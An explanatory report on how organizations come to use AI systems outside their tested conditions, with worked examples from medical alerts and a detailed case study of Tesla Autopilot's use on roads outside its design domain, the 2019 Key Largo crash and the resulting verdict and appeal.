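# Organizational Pressure to Deploy AI Beyond Its Tested Conditions

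## Tested conditions, permitted conditions and actual use

Developers test an artificial intelligence (AI) system on a limited range of roads, patients or texts, and the results support using it within that range. The organizations that sell or run the system often have reasons to want it used more widely. A feature that works on more roads is easier to sell, and a hospital or social network that has already paid for a tool saves money by applying it to more patients or posts. In one simple case of wider use, a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, the driver had Tesla's Autopilot switched on along a two-lane county road. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that the instructions warned drivers to use it only on divided, limited-access highways.

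A system's *validated operating envelope*, or its *tested conditions* for short, is the set of conditions in which somebody has tested it and found that it performs acceptably. If a maker tried a car in snow and it kept leaving its lane, snow lies outside the envelope despite the test. Conditions outside the envelope may be safe or dangerous, and often nobody knows which.

The idea of a stated envelope is most familiar from automated driving. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending it to AI in general. Khlaaf argued that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without specifying where it will operate, so the people who deploy it cannot tell when it is being used outside safe conditions. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no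 procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

### The envelope in cars, clinics and moderation

Car engineers write down an *operational design domain*, the conditions they designed a driving system for, such as types of road, speeds, weather and hours of the day. The standard definition, which *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes in full, also covers road or traffic features that must be present or absent, so a domain can require a median barrier or rule out stop signs.

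A design domain records the conditions engineers meant the system to handle, and testing can only sample them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that no one can list every driving situation, so testers try to cover the essential ones. ISO's draft standard for describing these domains, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), treats defining the domain as a first step in establishing what a system can do and leaves out basic test procedures. The written domain may also omit some of the software's limits. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), limits on a whole system, such as speed or weather, do not always match limits in the data its machine-learning parts depend on. For example, a domain might include all highways in daylight while the training images contain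 few highways with worn lane markings.

How far a design domain restricts the driver depends on the level of automation. The engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving systems into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines Levels 1 to 5 in plain terms in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

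| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drives, fully engaged |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed in some circumstances | Watches the road throughout and remains the driver |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Drives in some circumstances | Takes over when the system asks |
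| 4 | High automation | Drives within a limited domain | Rides as a passenger within that domain |
| 5 | Full automation | Drives everywhere | Rides as a passenger |

These levels describe the role the design gives each party. A driver who has stopped watching still has the driver's role, which is why many Level 2 cars include *driver monitoring*, sensors that estimate whether the driver is paying attention. The levels also determine who decides when to switch the system on. According to a chart by SAE International (2021), Level 3 and Level 4 features "will not operate unless all required conditions are met". The chart has no such line for Level 2. At that level, the driver judges whether switching on is appropriate, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. A car can therefore fit the Level 2 description and still steer itself on roads outside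 its design domain.

In medicine, a product's *intended use* covers the purpose, users, and patients or inputs that its maker names. An international standard quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists typical elements such as the medical indication, patient population, part of the body and setting. US law defines intended use by the "objective intent" of those responsible for the label, which their advertising or statements can show. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), however, a firm does not acquire a new intended use solely because it knows that clinicians are using its device in ways the label does not cover.

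A label also reveals little about the testing behind it. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, and only three of those trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission. The search relied on trial numbers in FDA summaries, so it may have missed some. Most of the other devices have at least been tested for accuracy on past data, but buyers often cannot work out the tested conditions from public information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 46.7% of the device summaries it reviewed gave no study design, 81.6% gave no number of sites, and only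 4.5% described the demographics of the people in the test. A hospital learns more from *external validation*, which tests a model on data from a different place or time than the data used to build it. Where possible, people other than the makers run the test.

Content moderation has no standard term of this kind. Its tested conditions are the languages and types of content in the test and the *confidence threshold*, the score above which a system acts without waiting for a person. Discourse, a maker of forum software, gives threshold values for Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. A threshold above 0.9 should flag only highly toxic posts, and one of about 0.85 can be used to warn authors before they post.

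Such a threshold may not carry over to another language. *Toxic Bias* found that Perspective scored German text as more toxic than other languages, so that on average a platform would moderate four times as many tweets and users in German as in English translations of the same material. Thresholds also go out of date. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google periodically updated the model without version numbers, which left outside users unsure whether an old test still described the system they were using. Perspective closes at the end of 2026.

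### What the system permits and what people do

*Permitted conditions* are those in which a person can in fact switch the system on, whether or not anyone has tested it there. *Actual use* is where and how people operate it. Suppose a maker has tested a steering feature only on highways, but the feature can be switched on wherever its camera detects lane markings. Its permitted conditions include many untested roads. One owner may stay within the tested conditions by habit, using the feature only on a highway commute, while another owner uses it on other roads.

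FAME's *Target operational domain* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, explains that the international standard uses this term for the conditions in which a company will expect its system to operate. The entry notes that these conditions may lie outside the design domain.

Makers can close the gap by technical means. *Usage gating* makes a system unavailable outside set conditions, and *geofencing* is usage gating by location, using a map of permitted roads or areas. *Envelope monitoring* checks during use whether conditions are still among those tested, and warns or stops if they are not. These methods all depend on what the system can detect. For example, a map can distinguish a highway from a county road, but it doesn't show whether either is foggy.

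Actual use is harder to observe than tested or permitted conditions. US companies must report certain crashes that involve systems at Level 2 automation or above, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists large gaps in the data. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, and many Level 2 cars record little about whether the system was on. A company may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential whether a crashed car was inside its design domain. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these reports whether crashes are more frequent outside the domain than inside it.

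European moderation data are somewhat better on one point, because platforms must disclose what share of their decisions are fully or partly automated and provide indicators of accuracy, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The first reports in the common format were not due until late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

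### How use widens

An AI system's use can widen to new places or conditions, new people or a new task, or it can widen because humans check the system less. Khlaaf's categories for describing an envelope help with all of these. A driving system that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in a storm. A skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresent darker skin may miss cancers there. A change in the people a system is used on can go unnoticed. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that 42% of the registered trials of cardiovascular devices excluded pregnant women, yet doctors may use the same devices in an obstetric emergency.

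The same error can have different consequences in a new task, so Khlaaf asks for a separate risk assessment for each application of a general-purpose model. A reduction in human checking is easier to overlook because the software and the patients may not change. Khlaaf lists nine roles that a "human in the loop" might play, including correction and accountability, and warns that vagueness about the role hides risk. If a nurse reviewed every alert during a trial, the trial tested the nurse and the software together, so a hospital that later acts on the alerts without that review is using an untested arrangement.

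### Why a test result does not travel

A tool that tested well can perform worse when only the patients change. In an invented example, a company builds an alert for a disease and tests it in a specialist clinic, where 10% of patients have the disease. The alert's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly does not flag, is 95%, so it wrongly flags the other 5%. The company then sells the alert to general practices, where 1% of patients have the disease. The calculation for 10,000 patients in each setting is as follows.

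| | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags (80% of them) | 800 | 80 |
| Patients without the disease | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False flags (5% of them) | 450 | 495 |
| All flags | 1,250 | 575 |
| Correct flags as a share of all flags | 800 / 1,250 = 64% | 80 / 575 = 14% |

The last row is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. In general,

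positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. In the clinic a doctor meets roughly one false flag for every two correct ones. In general practice there are six false flags for each correct one, and a doctor who finds most alerts wrong may well stop reading them. To get back to 64% with the same sensitivity, the company would have to raise specificity from 95% to about 99.5%.

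The software did not change, and some common measures would not show a problem. One is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it compares one case with one non-case, it stays the same however rare the cases become. The example is also optimistic because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, while general practices might see earlier and milder disease, which the alert could miss more often. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* warns that performance may not carry over when demographics, prevalence or clinical setting differ from those in the training data.

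### Drift, and the trouble with hindsight

An organization can leave its tested conditions without anyone deciding to do so. The best-known model of how this happens, from before modern AI, is in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997). It describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, past which an error or accident may occur. Staff constantly try small variations in how they do the job. Management pushes those variations toward lower cost, and the staff's own wish to save effort pushes them toward less work. Together, these pressures move the work away from the economic and workload boundaries and, over time, toward the limit of acceptable performance.

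People inside an organization rarely see this happening. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defense, so skipping one has no visible effect while the others hold. How close one department is to an accident therefore depends on which defenses other departments have already let lapse. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, where the people responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking had each economized in their own area.

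Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin would last, because people adapt to it and use it up. He thought it more promising to make the boundary of safe performance explicit and visible to the people working near it. For an AI system, the tested conditions are the closest thing to a visible boundary, though the true limit may lie beyond them or, if the tests were poor, inside them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people come to regard the drift as normal. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew members. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at the company that built the booster rockets had used data from earlier flights to advise against launching below 53°F, because cold threatened the rubber seals between booster segments. Managers overruled them,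 and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. NASA had known of trouble with the seals for some time, but its repairs seemed to work and the shuttles kept coming back, so the agency came to accept the risk. Vaughan called this process, in which departures from a norm become ordinary, the "normalization of deviance". On the eve of the launch, the engineers had too little data about the cold to persuade the managers that flying was unsafe. The same difficulty is familiar from AI, because a lack of testing leaves people without evidence of danger as well as without evidence of safety.

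Accounts like these can be criticized as hindsight. Investigators study organizations that had accidents, and many others may have bent the same rules under the same pressure without harm. A boundary that can be located only after someone crosses it can be made to fit almost any disaster. Rasmussen conceded part of this objection, noting that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke one. His answer was to study what shapes ordinary work instead of looking for violations.

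Vaughan answered the objection by reading what people had said at the time. The official report had led Vaughan to expect "amoral, calculating managers", but the archived transcripts showed people following NASA's own decision procedures. Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* concludes that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. The summary of the book in PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) still lists schedule pressure as a cause, along with scattered knowledge and a habit of explaining away unwelcome test results. These answers do not fully meet the objection. Without a count of organizations that drifted and came to no harm, the models can be used to explain how drift can lead to an accident, but not to estimate the probability that it will.

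### Grades of evidence for organizational pressure

*Organizational pressure* is a push toward wider use that comes from an organization's own goals, such as revenue, savings or speed. Evidence for it comes in three grades. The strongest is internal documents or testimony, such as an email, a planning paper or a sworn statement, in which someone inside the organization connects the wider use to a target or deadline. Even this evidence needs care, because the parties to a lawsuit choose which documents to put forward and a former employee may have a grievance.

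Visible incentives, such as pay, targets or fees that reward wider use, are weaker evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe such an incentive in medical AI, where investors value startups far more for regulatory clearance than for evidence of clinical benefit. This gives a startup a reason to skip a trial, but it does not show that any particular startup skipped one for that reason.

Inference from behavior alone is the weakest grade of evidence. An observer sees that a company widened the use of its system and supposes that pressure was the cause. But the company may have misjudged what the system could do, or run tests it never published. When Vaughan first read the Challenger report, she combined visible incentives with inference from behavior, and the transcripts later showed that her account of the managers' motives was wrong.

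## Tesla Autopilot on roads it was not designed for

Autopilot is Tesla's name for a set of driver-assistance features. In 2019 the two main ones were Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they form a Level 2 system. In 2017 US accident investigators asked Tesla to block the system on roads it was not designed for. Tesla did not, and in 2025 a Miami jury found the company partly responsible for a death on such a road.

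### The 2017 recommendation

Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, in 2016 when a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on struck a truck crossing the highway. The following year, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, wrote to six carmakers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the board asked them to limit Level 2 systems to the conditions those systems were designed for and to find better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged.

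Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said that only Tesla had failed to respond to its recommendations, KQED reported. Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW explained how their systems kept drivers engaged, and the board accepted their answers, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla to Face Fresh Autopilot Scrutiny After Company Snubs NTSB*. The board's acceptance therefore doesn't show that these carmakers had blocked their systems on unsuitable roads. Tesla had not formally corresponded with the officials who track recommendations, though it said it had updated Autopilot to warn inattentive drivers more often.

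Tesla later argued in court that under SAE's guidance, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when and where to switch the system on. This is accurate, but under the same guidance only Level 5 systems can operate without a limited design domain, so a Level 2 system still has one. Leaving the decision to the driver also doesn't stop a manufacturer from restricting the options. Tesla itself had done this by preventing Autosteer from running with a seatbelt unfastened, a door open or the headlights off, or above 90 mph. The judge cited both points in rejecting Tesla's argument.

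The board returned to the subject after a second death, in March 2018, when Walter Huang's Model X hit a highway divider in Mountain View, California, at about 70 mph. Autopilot was on and Huang was playing a game on a phone, according to Engadget's *NTSB chair eviscerates Tesla for inaction over Autopilot concerns* (2020). At its February 2020 hearing, the board faulted Tesla for doing too little to keep Autopilot on highways and to detect distraction, according to *NTSB comes down hard on Tesla, Driver Monitoring, AEB*. Huang was on a highway, so restricting Autopilot to highways would not have saved him, but better driver monitoring might have. Tesla judged attention by the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which a specialist on the board's staff called "a poor surrogate measure".

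The board also asked NHTSA, which does have power over carmakers, to examine whether the ability to use Autopilot outside its design domain posed an unreasonable risk. It repeated a 2017 request for a way to check that carmakers limit their systems to suitable conditions.

NHTSA (2020) declined both requests that June. It saw no need at the time for a defect investigation of Autopilot, and it called the checking method "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical". It explained that conditions include weather, lighting and traffic as well as type of road, and that the systems on sale differed widely and changed with software updates. Federal safety standards must by law be objective and practicable. If a car works only on mapped roads, testers also cannot safely try its other limits on a closed track.

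Tesla has since cited this letter as a rejection of the board's advice, but NHTSA was explaining why it could not write one test for every maker's system and every condition. A maker does not need such a test to restrict its own system to certain roads.

### The Key Largo crash

George McGee bought a 2019 Model S early that year, partly for a 100-mile commute between Boca Raton and Key Largo that he made two or three times a week. According to the District Court's order, the car's logs show that Autopilot was on for 84–91% of his driving time. Near his home, the route followed Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with no median, where people often walked and parked along the edge.

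Tesla's manual warned drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads. Tesla had also said that the feature was for roads with a center divider and was unlikely to work as intended on hills, near toll booths or on sharp curves. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the victims, found that Card Sound Road had all three and no divider. Mary Cummings, another of their experts, cited the manual's statement that Tesla labeled barriers for its vision system only on or near freeways and highways. She concluded that the system was effectively unable to detect such obstacles on other roads.

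The software limited cruise control to 45 mph away from highways and limited-access roads. The car could therefore distinguish the two kinds of road, but Tesla still let drivers use Autosteer on both.

On the night of April 25, 2019, McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. The display showed a message that cruise control would not brake, but the car kept steering. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car did not sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes. It ran through a T-intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

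McGee was often inattentive by Tesla's own measure. After three unheeded warnings, Autopilot locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. It locked McGee out 23 times in the three months he owned the car, or about once per commute. To restore it, he only had to pull over and shift into park and back into drive, and on average he was using it again after two and a half minutes. On the final trip, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from a second lockout. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use.

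According to Tesla, the car detected hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. If so, a driver could satisfy the monitoring system while looking at the floor.

McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He testified that he had known it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign, and that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

### The recall of December 2023

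NHTSA eventually investigated Autopilot and reached conclusions similar to the board's. It found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, while its firm control of the car and the ease of switching it on encouraged them to trust it. The agency called this a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority". It also considered the name misleading, since other makers used more cautious words such as "assist".

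Tesla responded in December 2023 with a voluntary recall, carried out through a software update. Cummings thought the new rules would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash. By 2025 Tesla had adopted a week-long suspension for repeated misuse, which Moore said would have prevented the crash. Judge Beth Bloom, who heard the case, remarked that Tesla could hardly claim to have adopted the suspension without considering the safety benefit.

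The recall did not restrict Autopilot to the roads Tesla had designed it for. NHTSA soon opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate and told Tesla that 20 crashes had occurred since the update. That figure is a reason to investigate further, but without the miles driven before and after the recall, it can't show whether crashes became less frequent.

### From the court's order to the verdict

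Benavides's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Bloom threw out the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but allowed others to go to trial. The remaining claims were that Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and failed to warn of its dangers.

Two of the design theories concerned limits on use. One was that Autopilot was defective because drivers could switch it on outside its design domain, although Tesla had the means to prevent this. The other was that it was defective because its monitoring let inattentive drivers keep using it. The experts also argued that the car should have warned McGee or braked once it detected the obstacles.

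Florida law made the first theory easier to argue. Under one of the state's tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary buyers expect, whether they use it as intended or in some other way that its maker could reasonably have foreseen. The test still covers a use that the manual warns against if the manufacturer could foresee that drivers would ignore the warning.

It was harder to show that restricting where Autopilot could be used would have prevented the crash. Moore conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. Cummings had no study showing that people reach for things more often with Autopilot on. Tesla called their conclusions speculation. Bloom answered that experts need a reliable basis, not certainty. Moore had such a basis in the logs, which showed how often McGee stopped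 paying attention while the car was steering. Without Autosteer, McGee would have had to keep the car in its lane himself, so a long look at the floor would have been riskier and probably less likely. This is plausible, but nobody can verify that he would have acted differently that night.

On August 1, 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with both plaintiffs.

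The result depended heavily on who the victims were. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver whom a jury finds 67% at fault collects nothing. Product liability therefore limits Tesla more when Autopilot injures a bystander than when it injures the driver, even if the defect is the same.

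### The appeal and Tesla's defense

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that it would "chill innovation, harm road safety" and invite similar decisions (Fortune, 2025). She refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business federation, lists the appeal as pending, and the latest entry is the Chamber's own filing of July 9.

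That filing, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), sets out the defense, starting with the driver's conduct. McGee was speeding and searching for a phone when he ran a stop sign, and the Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the consequences. Tesla's lawyers had made the same argument before trial. The plaintiffs' experts agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, and that McGee was better placed than Tesla to do so in the last five seconds.

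The jury largely accepted this, so it assigned McGee two-thirds of the blame. But the law allows an injury to have more than one cause. If a maker can foresee that some drivers will stop paying attention, it has to design for that, within reason.

The Chamber also argues that McGee "overrode every safety feature" by accelerating, which goes further than the facts both sides accepted before trial. They agreed that Autopilot stays engaged while the driver presses the accelerator by no more than 20%, and that McGee had not pressed it further. They disputed whether his pressing it had disabled automatic braking. Tesla also argued that the emergency brakes, which it designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, would not have responded to the side of a parked car anyway. That may well be right, and it weakens the claim that the car should have stopped itself, but it does not affect whether Autosteer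 should have been available on Card Sound Road.

The Chamber lists three features that the plaintiffs said were missing: geofencing to limit where Autopilot can be used, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. It argues that none was customary in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them, and warns that juries judge old products by newer standards. It adds that extra features have drawbacks. For example, a car might brake for a nonexistent hazard and be hit from behind. This is a serious objection to more sensitive braking. The brief contains no comparable example for geofencing, though a driver who relies on lane-keeping might be less safe on a road where it is unavailable.

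The Chamber also argues that there was no duty to warn, because everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous. Bloom had instead asked whether people know how risky it is to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she did not think the answer was obvious enough to keep the question from a jury.

The Chamber's broadest argument is about incentives. The plaintiffs said that a car with Autopilot needs geofencing, not that every car does. The Chamber argues that Tesla might therefore have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance at all, and that the public would lose technology that saves lives. But a carmaker can also reduce its liability by selling the feature and blocking it on roads outside its design domain.

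The punitive damages look more vulnerable on appeal than the finding of fault. Florida caps them at three times compensatory damages, and the two sides disagree about which compensatory figure to multiply.

| | Tesla's share only | All compensatory damages |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $42.57 million | About $129 million |
| Cap at three times that amount | $127.71 million | About $387 million |
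| Punitive award as a multiple | 4.7 | 1.6 |

Bloom used the full amount, which puts the $200 million award under the cap. The Chamber relies on a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision that used the defendant's share. It also argues that no punitive damages are due, since Florida requires recklessness comparable to manslaughter. In 2025 a state appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, reasoning that the system was state of the art and that Tesla had warned against misuse. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, adds that Tesla studied how drivers behaved with Autopilot and kept refining its warnings. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot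 crash verdict*.

### Whether a road limit was customary in 2019

The Chamber is right in the narrow sense that a practice followed by a single company is not an industry custom. Tesla told the court that in 2019 only General Motors (GM) could restrict a Level 2 system to its design domain. The plaintiffs' side counted more makers, but one of its examples, Cadillac, is a GM brand, and another, Ford's BlueCruise, did not go on sale until 2021.

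GM had sold that system, Super Cruise, since 2017 with a map-based limit on where it worked and a camera aimed at the driver. So two of the three features on the Chamber's list were already available in an American car when Tesla built McGee's. The Florida statute the Chamber cites also refers to the "state of the art of scientific and technical knowledge" at the time of manufacture. That wording is mainly about what was possible, and Super Cruise is good evidence that those two features were.

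Tesla's best reply is that Super Cruise needed tighter safeguards because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Bloom left it to the jury to decide how much this mattered. The difference may explain why GM acted first, but it does not justify making a hands-on system available on roads that its manual ruled out, especially as McGee's hands were apparently on the wheel.

Tesla's own expert acknowledged that the company could have restricted Autopilot to its design domain and had chosen not to. The car's navigation system could identify the class of road, its curvature and its speed limit.

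### How strong the evidence of pressure is

The expert's admission is the most important evidence about Tesla's decision because it shows that the company could have limited the roads on which Autopilot operated and chose not to. It doesn't show why. The strongest grade of evidence would also require an email or testimony connecting that choice to sales, data or a deadline.

Tesla had two incentives to leave Autopilot available on roads it was not designed for. McGee testified that he bought the most advanced package because he thought it would help on his long commute. A limit on where the system worked would have made it less useful to him. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, acknowledged that customers supply the data Tesla uses to improve Autopilot, so wider use could bring in data from more kinds of road. Neither fact shows that anyone at Tesla acted on these incentives.

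Tesla's marketing is the most visible evidence. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". It had staged parts of the video, and one car crashed during filming. Musk said that year that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. In a 2017 talk, he predicted that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

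These claims help explain why drivers might trust Autopilot too much, but their effect on McGee is uncertain. There is no evidence that he saw the 2016 video, and he said Musk's statements had not influenced his purchase. But he also said he had probably watched videos online, including one of people driving a Tesla with their hands off the wheel.

The claims are even weaker evidence of why Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. Two days before the crash, Musk argued that monitoring the driver makes sense only while a system is no more reliable than a person, and he expected that human intervention would soon "decrease safety". Someone who believed this would see little need for limits, with or without commercial pressure. Overconfidence is therefore a plausible alternative explanation, although it fits poorly with Tesla's manual, which described the system's limits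 quite accurately.

The court's decisions do not settle the question of motive either. Judge Bloom wrote before the trial that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had disregarded human life "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit". A judge must read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favor at that stage, so Bloom was ruling only on what a jury could conclude. The jury then awarded punitive damages but, as the Washington Legal Foundation notes, made no specific findings about Tesla's culpability. Tesla's conduct in the lawsuit is another reason for caution, because the evidence may be incomplete. Electrek reports that Bloom penalized the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had assured the plaintiffs that the crash data did not exist, and an outside researcher then retrieved it.

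There is strong evidence that Tesla knowingly left Autopilot available outside its design domain, and moderate evidence that it stood to gain from doing so. The claim that the prospect of gain motivated the decision remains an inference.

### Autopilot since the verdict

Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. One concerned a Model S that hit a fire truck on a California interstate in 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the driver. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The parties settled in September 2026 on confidential terms. Settlements like this one keep internal documents from coming out at trial.

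The legal limit could weaken. A bill in the Florida Senate would have restricted the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

Tesla has largely replaced Autopilot with Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that it offers for city streets as well as highways. In January 2026 it stopped including Autosteer on new cars in the United States and Canada. Cruise control remains standard, but buyers who want the car to steer itself have to pay for Full Self-Driving. Roads like Card Sound Road now fall within the uses Tesla describes, so the main questions about the newer system concern road conditions such as glare, fog and dust.

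## Tesla Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's successor to Autopilot, relies on cameras, which sun glare, fog or airborne dust can impair. The software must detect when the cameras' view is too poor for driving. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether FSD does this reliably and warns drivers in time. By early December 2026, the agency had apparently announced neither a recall nor a final finding.

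### What a degradation detector has to do

A degradation detector is a form of envelope monitoring software that checks how well a driving system's sensors are working. It has to detect poor camera visibility, determine whether the car can safely continue, warn the driver, and hand over control while the driver can still act.

Poor visibility is hard to detect from the camera image alone. If dust hides a stopped car, software that looks for cars may find none and treat the road as clear. Software that checks for poor visibility has to rely on indirect signs, such as low contrast or a washed-out patch around the sun. A car on a highway also keeps moving while its software assesses the image, whereas eye-screening software can reject a blurred photograph and wait for a better one.

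The time available is short. Suppose a car is traveling at 70 mph, or 31.3 meters per second. The driver takes 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the problem and press the brake, and the car then slows by 6 meters per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate) = 31.3 × 2.5 + 31.3² / (2 × 6) ≈ 78 + 82 = 160 meters.

At 70 mph the car covers 160 meters in about 5 seconds, so a later warning does not leave room to stop.

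| Warning before the car would reach the obstacle | Distance left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 seconds | 160 m | Stops just short |
| 4 seconds | 125 m | 46 mph |
| 3 seconds | 94 m | 63 mph |
| 2 seconds | 63 m | 70 mph |

These inputs are illustrative. A driver might steer around the obstacle instead of braking, and a wet road would lengthen the braking distance. Each extra second of reaction time or detector delay adds 31 meters. If the detector needs two seconds to recognize the dust and another to issue the alert, the dust has to come into view about 250 meters before the obstacle.

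In fog, it may be impossible to see 160 meters ahead. With 100 meters of visibility and the same assumptions, a driver can stop in time only at about 50 mph or less. A useful detector therefore has to respond to the fog itself, by warning the driver or slowing the car before an obstacle appears.

A very sensitive detector would do this more often but would also raise more false alarms. Suppose the cameras are badly impaired in one minute of driving out of 200. A detector that catches 90% of those minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the others would give about two false alarms for every correct one. Drivers might learn to ignore it, and braking at each alarm would risk rear-end crashes. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in Teslas, citing the low hazard it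 had found. That investigation did not test visibility alerts, but its outcome suggests that some unnecessary braking is tolerable if it allows earlier warnings.

### From radar to cameras alone

Teslas once combined cameras with a forward-facing radar. Radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, and glare from low sun does not affect radar. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching to cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says Tesla developed a degradation detector as part of this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Tesla also switched off the radar in older cars that had one.

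Elon Musk defended the decision in private messages to Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor and an open critic of FSD. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes Musk as arguing that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". Musk expected pure vision to be safer than vision with radar.

Ordinary car radar measures distance and speed well but locates objects only roughly, so it can register an overhead sign as an obstacle in the lane. When the radar and the cameras disagree, the software has to rely on one of them, and a wrong choice can make the car brake hard for no reason.

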